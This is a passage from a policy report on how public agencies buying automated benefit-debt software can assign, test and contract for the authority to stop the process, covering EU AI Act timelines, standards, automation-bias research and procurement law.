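| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |

The dates apply to Articles 14, 20, 26 and 27, and to the provider's duty to complete a conformity assessment. So as of December 2026, vendors of benefits software do not have to hold a declaration of conformity for it, and agencies have no duty under Article 26 to suspend it.

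The rule for older systems covers any type and model whose first unit the provider sold before the relevant date, including units sold later, as long as the design stays the same. An agency that signs a contract in 2029 for a product first sold in 2027 may receive no declaration, and may have no duty under the Act to suspend the system until August 2030. Before then, the agency will mostly have to rely on its contract and national law for a stop function and the right to use it.

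### The unfinished standard on human oversight

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standard finished so far concerns how the provider runs its business. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as the first standard written to support the Act. It covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI, and became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

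A separate standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as under development, along with drafts on logging and transparency. DIN, the German standards body, opened the draft for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. The table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is promising, with headings on the time available to react, cases in which people cannot intervene in real time, measures left to the deployer, and reviewing who has been given oversight. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output separately from moving the whole system to a safe state.

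A requirement to work out how quickly someone must react would be particularly useful to the benefits agency, which has one night between scoring and posting. But the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It might require a vendor to specify that someone must be able to respond within eight hours, but the agency would still have to put someone on the rota.

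The first edition may also leave known problems unresolved. CEN and CENELEC are temporarily letting draft AI standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. When a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry are held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the oversight draft takes this route, the first edition may not close a gap in the stop requirements that a city objected to in September.

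Until the standard is ready, providers can use official guidance such as the guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Organisations that develop, sell or only use AI can seek certification. The auditor reads the organisation's AI policy, risk and impact assessments and internal audit results, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether practice matches the documents. The organisation must also explain which of the controls in the standard's annex it applies and why it leaves any out.

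Several of these controls are relevant to stopping a system, including those on roles and responsibilities, monitoring, event logs and how responsibilities are divided with customers. An auditor might well ask a vendor how it handles an urgent request to switch off a customer's system. But the audit covers the management system and samples its records, so the certificate doesn't mean that anyone has tested the stop function in the product the agency is buying.

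The scope statement shows which parts of the organisation the certificate covers. A certificate for "design and development of document-processing software" at one office might exclude the hosting team and a subcontractor that answers the phone at weekends. They may matter most when someone needs to stop the process. A buyer should compare the scope with the product, sites and support arrangements in the bid.

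Certificates normally last three years. The certification body does surveillance audits at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal, so a valid certificate can be based on a visit from many months ago. A notified body's certificate under the AI Act can last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act either. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act's requirements for a provider's quality management system and found that existing standards do not match them as written. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 lacks the compliance strategy, including conformity assessment, that the Act requires. EN 18286 fills that gap. adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the standard's title means compliance with the whole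 Act. A general management standard leaves an organisation more room to set its own objectives.

The benefits agency could seek its own certification. That would be much better evidence about stop authority than the vendor's certificate, because the auditor would examine the agency's roles and might interview the manager. But the agency could still leave the manager's role empty soon after the audit.

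### The three kinds of evidence compared

Contract evidence here means whatever the buyer requires the vendor to show about this particular installation, plus the buyer's own delegation of authority and the results of stop tests.

| | Conformity assessment | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Contract evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The provider's system, its documentation and its quality management | An organisation's AI management system, within a stated scope | One installation, including the agency's staff, queues and contractors |
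| Issuer | The provider for most public uses; a notified body or authority for some | An independent certification body | The vendor and the buyer, with observers at tests |
| Date | Before the system goes on the market, and after a substantial modification | At certification, with yearly surveillance over three years | At acceptance, and again whenever the contract requires |
| Question answered | Did the provider design the system so that people can stop it? | Does the organisation manage its AI work in an orderly way? | Can the person on duty stop this process tonight? |
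| Consequence of failure | Correction, withdrawal or recall, and possibly fines | Corrective action, or loss of the certificate | Whatever the contract provides, such as refusal to accept the system, repair or termination |

A regulator may take months to investigate a defective stop function, while a failed test before acceptance can keep the system from going live. If the supplier loses its ISO certificate, the agency still has the same software, and it has no remedy unless the contract mentions the certificate.

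### Valid papers and nobody to stop the letters

Suppose in 2029 the benefits agency runs a replacement system that first went on sale in 2028. The vendor has completed its internal assessment, signed the declaration and registered the system. The supervisor's screen has a stop button, which halted the scoring within ten seconds in the vendor's tests. The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has two years left, and its scope includes the support desk. The agency's impact assessment assigns oversight to the head of overpayments, who has taken the training and holds the only account that can use the button.

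In May, the head of overpayments moves to another department. IT closes the account that evening, as its security policy requires, and the successor will not start for three weeks. On the second Saturday, a duty officer notices that the software is treating one-off back pay as regular wages and that 900 letters will go to the print contractor on Sunday night.

The stop button on the duty officer's screen is greyed out. The weekend IT desk can't grant supervisor rights without approval from the head of overpayments. The vendor's engineer could halt the scoring, but the vendor accepts such requests only from the customer's registered contact, who has left, so the letters go out.

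The vendor's declaration is still accurate, because the product has a stop function that an authorised person can use. Its ISO certificate is also still valid, and an auditor might even commend the engineer for refusing an unverified caller. The agency's own impact assessment is out of date, and Article 27 requires the agency to update it when the oversight arrangements change. The agency has probably also breached Article 26, because nobody is assigned to oversight. The law therefore covers this failure, but a regulator would most likely learn of it through complaints about the letters.

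There is some evidence that agencies would make this kind of mistake. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a consultant who helps organisations prepare for the Act reports repeatedly finding the same gaps in deployers' evidence, beginning with the belief that Article 26 is "the vendor's job". This is one consultant's experience, the article gives no counts, and the clients were not necessarily public bodies.

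### What the papers can replace

A small municipality could fairly object that it has nobody who can inspect a vendor's quality system or read a technical file, and that it would waste everyone's time if fifty municipalities each sent their own questions. EU legislators had a similar concern about companies, and in the Digital Omnibus they asked for standards that help avoid duplicated assessment, testing and documentation where several EU laws apply to one product.

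A small buyer can reasonably accept a declaration of conformity instead of investigating separately whether the vendor designed a stop function, considered its risks and wrote instructions for it. For most public-sector systems this means relying on the vendor's word, but the vendor faces legal consequences if the declaration is wrong. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a suitable scope, or evidence that the vendor follows EN 18286, can replace many questions about how the vendor trains staff, controls changes and handles incidents. Procurement law determines how far a buyer may insist on particular certificates.

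Buyers may also be able to reuse the vendor's own test of the stop function. If ten municipalities buy the same version, one well-documented test could show all of them how quickly the scoring halts and what keeps running afterwards. They would need a new test only when the vendor changes something relevant.

A certificate or conformity assessment cannot replace the local arrangements, which are the named person who may suspend the process, the weekend deputy, their working accounts, and the route from the scoring software to the letterbox. These arrangements require the least technical expertise to check. A municipality can ring its duty officer on a Saturday, ask for a halt to a batch of dummy letters, and see whether the printer stops, all without an engineer.

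## Deciding who may stop the process, and when

Before publishing a tender, a buyer can decide who may stop a process, with little help from vendors. Staff follow one case from the incoming data to the person it affects, list what they could halt along the way, and assign each item a role, a deputy and hours of cover. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this kind of exercise, with entries for who can halt the system, the thresholds for acting and how to escalate a problem. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that detailed answers required both people who work with the system and experts in the technology and its governance. The benefits agency would therefore invite a caseworker, the IT desk and the print contractor.

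### Following a payslip to the letterbox

The agency's map of the process runs from the payslip reader through the scoring, the queue and the letter program to the print contractor. At each handover, the agency should record who can stop the process, how long stopping it takes and which steps continue afterwards. Freezing the queue, for instance, does not stop letters the contractor has already printed. The contractor's dispatch room is the last place where stopping the process can still prevent harm, so the agency needs its out-of-hours number at least as much as the vendor's.

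The map has to include what happens after the letter is sent. If people who don't reply within a month lose part of their benefit, that deduction is a second point of effect, probably in different software. In Michigan, a map that included these later steps would have shown that the head of the collections unit had no power to stop collections. The map also has to include copies of the agency's scores, because halting the letters does not withdraw scores passed to, for example, a housing office.

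Staff can then list what they might halt, from narrow to wide:

- one case, such as a single disputed debt
- a class of cases, such as every claim with a payslip in one payroll company's format
- a model version, so that the agency goes back to an earlier version or reads payslips by hand
- everything, meaning all letters and, if necessary, all deductions

A narrow stop disrupts less, but the buyer has to write the software requirements for it into the tender. The agency can hold back one payroll format only if the system records the format of each payslip. It can halt a model version only if the vendor knows which version is running, including the version of the upstream supplier's model, and keeps an alternative ready.

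### A role, a deputy and hours of cover

The agency should assign the authority for each stop to a role, because people change jobs, and appoint a deputy for when the holder is away. Someone with that authority must be available whenever letters can take effect. A team that works forty hours a week is absent for the other 128, and queued letters can go out at any time during them. The agency could pay a duty officer to cover those hours. A small municipality might prefer to have its contractor post letters only on weekday afternoons, which costs almost nothing and reduces the hours that need cover.

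Some of the roles will have no means of acting. Corporate Compliance Insights describes this problem in banking, where the vendor often has the power to take an AI system offline, and a named owner inside the bank has no real authority unless the contract grants it. An agency that finds such a gap at this stage can still require the missing power in the tender.

### When staff must stop, and when they may

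A mandatory trigger obliges the holder to stop the process, while a permissive trigger leaves it to the holder's judgement. An agency needs both because people using their own judgement tend to wait rather than stop the process. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military decision-making, cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. A manager who halts a good batch will have to explain that action, whereas letting a bad batch go out counts as inaction.

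Mandatory triggers work only if the person on duty can tell whether they have occurred. Three cases with the same error in one day is a usable trigger, and so is a model update that nobody at the agency has accepted. The risk test in Article 26 of the EU AI Act is too hard to apply in one night.

The law also sets some mandatory triggers. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, people in the UK can object when a public authority processes their personal data for a public-interest task. The authority must then stop that processing unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's rights, or needs the data for legal claims. A successful objection stops only that person's case, but an agency could also count objections and treat several with the same cause as a trigger for a wider stop.

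The main question for permissive triggers is how much the holder must know before suspending the process. Reasonable suspicion that one error affects more than one case should be enough, without proof of its cause or of any illegality.

Restarts need their own conditions, since Robodebt resumed after its 2017 pause with its central fault intact. Whoever approves a restart should see an explanation of the fault, a successful run on the cases that went wrong, and a list of people who had already received a letter. Retiring the system should also be an option. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, recommends that agencies plan for failing systems so that they are willing to retire those that don't deliver adequate results.

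If a duty officer can stop the process for only twelve hours, the agency has to decide in advance what happens when the stop expires. For debt letters, the sensible default is to hold them until someone approves the restart.

### A completed table for the overpayment letters

In the table below, the head of service quality is a manager who reports to the chief executive and has no debt-recovery target. "Posting hours" are all hours when letters can go out or deductions can start.

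| What stops | Who may order it, and the deputy | Cover | Must stop when | May stop when | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Any caseworker; team leader | Office hours | The person formally objects, or the letter and the payslip show different wages | The caseworker doubts the debt | Team leader |
| One class of cases | Overpayments manager; duty officer | Posting hours | Three cases in a day show the same error | Two cases look alike | Head of service quality |
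| One model version | Overpayments manager; duty officer | Posting hours | The model has changed without the agency's acceptance | Errors in the daily sample rise | Head of service quality, after a run on the failed cases |
| All letters | Overpayments manager or head of service quality; duty officer | Posting hours | The law has changed and nobody has confirmed the software, or the logs have stopped recording | Nobody knows how far an error extends | Head of service quality, with a lawyer's signature |
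| All deductions | Overpayments manager or head of service quality; duty officer | Posting hours | The agency has stopped all letters because it calculated debts wrongly | Debts already in collection may contain the error | Head of service quality, with a lawyer's signature |

The caseworker who finds twelve misread payslips on a Friday evening now contacts the overpayments manager. Because there are more than three errors, the manager must halt at least that class of cases. The manager may also halt all the letters, since nobody yet knows whether the error is limited to one payroll format. If the manager doesn't answer within fifteen minutes, the caseworker rings the duty officer.

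Two people can halt all the letters, which raises the risk of diffused responsibility that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example. The agency can specify whom the caseworker calls first, that either person may act alone, and that neither may cancel the other's stop.

The table fails if the duty officer falls ill and nobody notices. The contractor could post letters only after the duty officer releases them each morning, so that none go out if the officer is absent.

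### How many letters go out before the stop

The damage depends on four lengths of time. Detection runs from the first faulty letter the system produces to the moment someone notices the fault. Decision runs from then until someone with authority orders the stop, which needs further time to take hold. The hold period counts in the agency's favour, because letters still inside it have not reached anyone. So:

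*letters that take effect = hourly rate × (detection time + decision time + time for the stop to take hold − hold period)*

If the answer is negative, the number of letters is zero. In the invented figures below, the agency delivers 500 letters an hour to people's online accounts, around the clock.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Taking hold | Hold period | Letters that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
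| No hold | 6 hours | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | None | 4,750 |
| Hold added | 6 hours | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 8 hours | 750 |
| Hold added, faster decision | 6 hours | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 8 hours | 0 |

The authority table mainly shortens the time it takes to decide whether to stop the process. If there is no hold on outgoing letters, deciding two hours sooner prevents 1,000 from being sent. If there is a hold, it prevents the last 750.

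The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that a stop freezes every letter still in the hold. The second assumption is easy to get wrong. If the stop halts only the scoring, the letters in the hold still go out on schedule and the total is 4,750 again, so the eight hours do not reduce it.

The hold also achieves nothing if the agency relies on complaints to detect problems, because people can't complain about a letter before it arrives. If the first complaint comes six hours after the first letter takes effect, an eight-hour hold means detection takes fourteen hours, and 4,750 letters still go out.

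Someone therefore has to look at the letters during the hold. If the fault affects one letter in twenty, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one bad letter about 95% of the time. One person can read 60 letters in a morning or less.

The calculation is simpler for an agency that posts one batch a day, because a stop works only if it comes before the van leaves. If the van leaves at six on Saturday morning and a caseworker finds the error at half past five on Friday evening, the agency has twelve and a half hours to act. That is plenty of time if the caseworker can reach someone who may order the stop.

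### Whether the named person will notice

The sample works only if its reader recognises a bad letter, and researchers have long doubted that people can oversee algorithms in this way. Green (2021; final version 2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies expected, and that the policies gave a false sense of security while helping vendors and agencies avoid accountability. He proposed "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show empirical evidence that its form of oversight works, then obtain public review and approval.

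Most of the later experiments support his doubts. In the one closest to a benefits office, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and varied their accuracy between participants, from 53% to 100%.

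The chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy from 49% to 70% on average. The researchers measured the harm from bad advice on 35 harder-than-average questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without the chatbot got 38% of these right, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. It cut accuracy by about two-thirds on the easy questions in that set, but there were only four.

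The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, which matters even more for stop authority. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, and caseworkers followed its suggestions about as often whatever its quality. An agency that relies on its caseworkers to notice when a model gets worse could therefore take a long time to find out.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which 528 people chose candidates with help from a simulated AI. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates in each of four rounds, with no AI in the first round. HR Dive reports that they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates with no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias, and with a severely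 biased one, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in 2023, with somewhat different results. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. They worked with no AI, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

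The warning made no visible difference, as participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Choices made with the generic AI disadvantaged women and Italians. Even when either AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion (unwillingness to accept a machine's advice) rather than automation bias (relying on it too much).

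Participants in follow-up interviews asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for clear guidelines on this. Mandatory triggers are one way to provide them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-assisted annotations. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Having to fill in a form with twenty fields could therefore discourage people from ordering a stop.

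Other evidence suggests that expertise and training may reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target-identification task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and a chance to revise their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Their training may explain this, but the researchers say they cannot prove it.

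Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since the Los Angeles caseworkers said only about half of their questions resembled their daily work. A debt specialist reading payslips might do better, though probably not well enough to be the agency's only way of detecting errors.

None of these experiments tested whether anyone would suspend a whole process; most measured whether people corrected or followed advice in single cases. Recognizing a problem is much easier for a manager who sees a count of twelve identical errors than for a caseworker who sees one plausible debt. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field more broadly for empirical work that consists mostly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

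Naming a person is therefore necessary but not enough, and the agency should focus on what that person sees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and showing them the system's confidence and limits when they decide. The agency could also slip known mistakes into the daily sample and count how many the readers catch. If they catch only half, the chance that a sample of 60 letters triggers an alarm falls from 95% to about 78%, and the agency needs about 120 letters to restore it to 95%.

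### Whether the stop should sit with the team that benefits

In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, an executive who runs AI and data governance at Adobe argues that someone outside the team that gains from deploying an AI system should have the authority to stop it. The executive writes that most large companies leave the decision with someone whose main job is shipping products and meeting revenue targets, and that ethics officers and governance councils can only warn that person. At Adobe, every AI system has a named owner, and a central steering committee with escalation authority reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team.

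The article gives no evidence that Adobe has stopped a faulty system sooner as a result, but Gaudeul and colleagues provide some support for the general worry. Their interviewees put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. In Robodebt, a public-sector example, the official who suggested declaring a major incident had to persuade a superior who was running the same scheme.

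But an independent holder is further from the work. Michigan's director, for example, testified that she hadn't known of the problems with MiDAS. Distance also makes the decision take longer, and in the example above, each extra hour means another 500 letters. And someone with no responsibility for recovering debts may stop the process too readily, because the delay doesn't affect them.

It is probably best to let people on both sides stop the process, but only an independent person restart it. The overpayments manager is close enough to the process to act quickly. If the manager hesitates because of a recovery target, the head of service quality can order the stop instead, and the mandatory triggers leave less room for hesitation. A restart is less urgent, so it can wait for someone who has to learn the facts first. Pressure from the recovery target is also likely to be strongest at that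 point, because the backlog grows every day the process is stopped. A municipality too small to have a separate quality team could let its chief executive decide on restarts, or a neighbouring municipality if the law allows it.

### Automatic circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a software rule that halts a process when some measurement crosses a limit. In *The red flag for AI?*, Matt Palmer, who runs national cyber defence for a small island state, argues that testing, live monitoring and circuit breakers control repeated errors better than a person reviewing every decision. He compares routine human review with Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk sixty yards ahead of a motor vehicle. He would keep human review for the few decisions that seriously affect an individual, and suggests that a genuinely different AI model could review other decisions.

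The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, took a stricter view in a 2025 resolution that Palmer criticises. It held that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

The figures support Palmer on speed, because a breaker needs no decision time. If it checks the letters every hour and catches the fault at the first check, only 750 letters take effect with no hold period, the same number as with an eight-hour hold and a three-hour human decision. Adding a two-hour hold to the breaker reduces the number to zero. This combination would also meet much of the Assembly's concern, because the process stops before anyone has received a letter, and nobody has to review each one.

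However, a breaker can detect a fault only if it affects something the breaker measures. A limit on the share of people whose recorded wages had doubled since the previous month would catch the misread payslips. Robodebt's income averaging might not have tripped any limit, because the fault was there from the start and each day's output looked much like the last. A lawyer or an experienced caseworker could have spotted it in a single file. The agency therefore needs a breaker to detect sudden changes and people to check a sample of files for errors that have always been there.

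A debt letter arguably belongs among Palmer's exceptions too, since it seriously affects the person who receives it. Even if a breaker can stop the batch, someone still needs to be able to listen to that person and cancel the debt.

Whoever sets the breaker's limit shares the authority to stop the process. A manager who finds the alarms annoying could raise the limit until they cease, which would in effect cancel every future stop. The agency should treat raising the limit or switching off the breaker as a restart that requires approval from the head of service quality.

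### The cost of stopping wrongly

People reject good outputs as well as accepting bad ones, so some stops will be mistakes. In the food-stamp experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Kahn and colleagues describe a much more serious case. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

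How much harm a wrongful stop does depends mostly on what the process delivers. Holding correct debt letters over a weekend delays some repayments by two days, and few recipients would mind. Holding benefit payments over the same weekend could leave thousands of people without money for food or rent, and a payment on Monday doesn't undo a missed rent payment. Holding permits falls somewhere in between, because a shop that can't open without one loses trade every day. Stopping a system that selects businesses for inspection may leave a dangerous kitchen open.

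A rough rule can help an agency set its permissive triggers. If a stop would do a tenth as much harm as it would prevent, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a real fault is above one in ten. Two matching errors in debt letters might well suggest a chance that high. If the stop would do half as much harm as it would prevent, the chance has to be above one in two, and the manager should look at more files first. Nobody will know these figures exactly, but agreeing on rough ones in advance is easier than arguing about them when a fault is suspected.

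The agency can also reduce the harm from wrongful stops, chiefly by controlling letters and payments separately. If the payments themselves may be wrong, a stop can switch each person to the last amount a caseworker confirmed. Some people will then receive too much for a few days, and the agency should decide beforehand whether it will ask for that money back.

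## Asking bidders for proof and testing the stop

Once the benefits agency has decided who may halt its debt letters, it can ask bidders to prove that their software will let those people do it. Published guidance on buying AI helps with structuring the tender, but the agency itself will have to write most of the questions about halting the letters.

In May 2025, the engineering association IEEE released IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for this kind of purchase. IEEE (2025) describes it as a set of definitions and a process model for governments that buy AI and automated decision systems. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* lists its six processes: problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. Evaluating the vendor separately from the solution is useful because a vendor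 with an excellent support desk may still sell a stop button that doesn't stop the letters. The agency can ask about staffing and hours in the vendor evaluation and ask for a live demonstration in the solution evaluation.

IEEE also runs a course based on the standard, with risk registers, rubrics for scoring vendors and templates for monitoring contracts. The standard is 177 pages long and costs about €167. A small municipality might start with the open-access chapter in which Waters and Miller outline the draft version and its tools.

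The Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public procurement, publishes a free guide to buying AI. Its *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises buyers to include rollback and incident response in contracts, define how staff escalate incidents, and consider human oversight when comparing bids. Its *Key questions to ask* adds questions about the fallback if the model gives poor answers and who is responsible for handling errors and incidents. These points are useful, but none covers who may suspend the system. A vendor could address them all well and still leave the agency unsure whether its duty officer can stop a Saturday batch.

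### Six questions, each with its proof

Markham warns that a checklist of questions for suppliers easily grows long and produces little usable evidence. The agency could keep to six questions and ask for something it can inspect in reply to each.

| Question to the bidder | Proof |
|---|---|
| Who at your company, and at each upstream supplier, can suspend the service? | A list of roles, hours and phone numbers, with the relevant extract from each upstream contract |
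| Which of our staff can suspend it without your help? | A table of access rights, and a trial account that the agency can use |
| How long does a halt take, at normal and at double volume? | Time-stamped logs from a test |
| What happens to work already in progress? | A list of every place where outputs can wait, and what a stop does at each |
| When did other customers last suspend the service, and what happened? | Anonymised logs of up to three suspensions, or a fresh test if there were none |
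| Can you show us? | A live halt, using the agency's dummy cases, at a moment the agency chooses |

The question about access rights is probably the most important, because a good answer makes several of the others less urgent. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, already expects something similar of investment firms that use another company's trading algorithms. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says their contracts should let them suspend trading without depending on the provider's "consent or intervention". A benefits agency could copy that wording almost unchanged.

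Evaluators should be careful with answers about past suspensions. A bidder that reports none may have a very reliable product, or its customers may have had no way to suspend it, while a bidder that reports three, with times, has at least shown that the mechanism works. If the agency marks bidders down for past suspensions, they will learn not to report them.

The live demonstration appears to conflict with the Open Contracting Partnership's handout *Buying AI* (2026), which tells buyers to ask whether a vendor can show the system working in a similar agency, "not a demo". That is sound advice for judging accuracy, since vendors choose flattering examples for their demonstrations. It is harder to follow when testing the stop, because another agency is unlikely to halt its live benefit letters for a visitor. The buying agency can avoid most of this selection by writing the demonstration script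 itself. It can bring its own dummy payslips, let the batch run halfway, and then ask the vendor to halt one payroll format while the rest continue.

### Weak and strong answers

The answers below are invented, but the weak ones should be familiar to anybody who has read a software tender.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend the service? | "You can pause the platform at any time, and our support team treats every concern as a priority." | "Three of your roles can hold letters from their own accounts. Our night engineer will do it for any of them after ringing back to check who is calling, normally within ten minutes. Our model supplier can withdraw its model without notice. Payslips would then go to a manual queue." |
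| What happens to work in progress? | "All processing ceases immediately when the user presses Stop." | "Scoring stops within ten seconds, and letters in your queue stay there. We cannot recall files that your print contractor already has. We can delay sending each file until an hour before printing, and you would need the contractor's agreement to cancel after that." |

Both weak answers may be true, but an evaluator can't check them, because "you" could be anyone at the agency and "all processing" could mean only the vendor's own software. The strong answers give roles, times and places that the agency can test later.

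In the strong answers, bidders also admit what they can't do. An inexperienced evaluator might give more marks to a bidder that promises everything, so the scoring guide should reward bidders for identifying something outside their control and offering a workaround.

### Minimum requirement, scored criterion or contract duty

A minimum requirement excludes any bidder that fails it. It suits the few things the agency cannot do without, as long as evaluators can check them before the award. For the debt letters, there are three: the agency's own staff can suspend the process without the vendor's consent, the stop can hold letters as well as scoring, and benefit payments can continue during the suspension.

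A scored criterion suits improvements, such as a faster halt, a narrower one or a better manual fallback. It is a poor way to secure something essential because a bidder can make up the lost points with a lower price. Suppose price counts for 60 points out of 100, with the cheapest bid getting all 60 and the others proportionately fewer, and the stop function counts for five. One bidder offers a system with no usable stop for €1 million. Another offers a system with a complete stop for €1.1 million and scores the same on everything else. The cheaper bid gets 60 points for price and none for the stop, while the other gets 54.5 and 5. The cheaper bid wins by half a point, so the agency has to buy the system without a usable stop.

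Contract duties suit things a bidder can't do until the system is running, such as answering the phone at night, warning of a change of upstream supplier and taking part in repeat tests. Bidders accept these duties in their tenders but prove later that they meet them.

EU law generally treats a company's track record as evidence of whether it is fit to do the work, and does not let buyers score it again when they compare tenders. The agency can therefore use logs of past suspensions to check a bidder's ability, or to support the bidder's claims about halting times, but should avoid awarding points for experience itself.

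### What procurement law allows

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) governs larger public contracts in EU countries. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 does the same for most public bodies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Within limits, both allow buyers to ask bidders demanding questions about stopping an AI-mediated process.

The criteria must relate to the subject matter of the contract. The time it takes to halt the debt letters clearly does, and so does the availability of the engineers who would support this system. A vendor's signature on a general pledge on responsible AI probably does not.

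The demands must also be proportionate. The UK Act requires buyers to consider the nature, complexity and cost of the contract when they set award criteria. Requiring round-the-clock engineers would be hard to justify for a €30,000 tool that sorts emails about parking permits, where a help desk in office hours would do, but easier to justify for software that can send thousands of wrong debt letters over a weekend. If the agency has already calculated how many letters the software sends per hour, it can use that calculation as its written justification.

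Equal treatment mostly affects how the agency runs the demonstration. Every bidder needs the same script, dummy cases, notice and time, and the agency must publish what it will assess before it sees the tenders. The current supplier has an advantage because it knows how the agency's letter queue works. The agency can reduce that advantage by giving all bidders a description of the queue and a test copy to connect to.

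The rules on proof limit how far a buyer can insist on a particular certificate. Article 44 of the directive, on *Test reports, certification and other means of proof*, lets a buyer require a test report or certificate from a conformity assessment body. A buyer that names a specific body must also accept certificates from equivalent ones. If a bidder, through no fault of its own, could not get the document in time, the buyer must consider other suitable proof, such as a technical file. The UK Act also forbids buyers from demanding particular qualifications without allowing equivalents. The same caution applies to requiring ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which covers an organisation's AI management system rather than whether a particular process can be stopped.

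The simplest way to stay neutral is to specify the result, such as "No letter leaves more than five minutes after the order", which leaves the design open. A requirement for "a red stop button on the supervisor's dashboard" describes a particular product.

Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle than bidders sometimes suggest. Article 21 of the directive restricts what a buyer may disclose to others, and the UK Act lets authorities withhold sensitive commercial information from publication in some circumstances, but neither rule entitles a bidder to withhold information from the buyer. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins' *Governance of AI in the Public Sector* advises public bodies not to accept "It's proprietary" as an excuse, and suggests non-disclosure agreements, secure rooms for auditors, and confidentiality rings, which limit a document to named readers. A stop test rarely needs any of these,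 since observers can time a halt without seeing the code. The upstream contract is more sensitive, but a redacted extract or a signed letter from the upstream supplier should be enough.

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the current EU rules with a single regulation (*Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*). Under the proposal, quality criteria should normally carry at least 30% of the weight (*Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*), which would make it harder for a low price to outweigh a missing stop. Jones Day considers adoption unlikely before late 2027 (*Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, 2026), so tenders in the coming year will probably follow the current directive.

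### Keeping the burden on small vendors down

A company with twelve employees may have an excellent stop function but nobody free to document it for every municipality that asks. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong contract negotiations or make them fail. Another risk is that only large vendors bid, leaving the agency with less choice and possibly a worse product.

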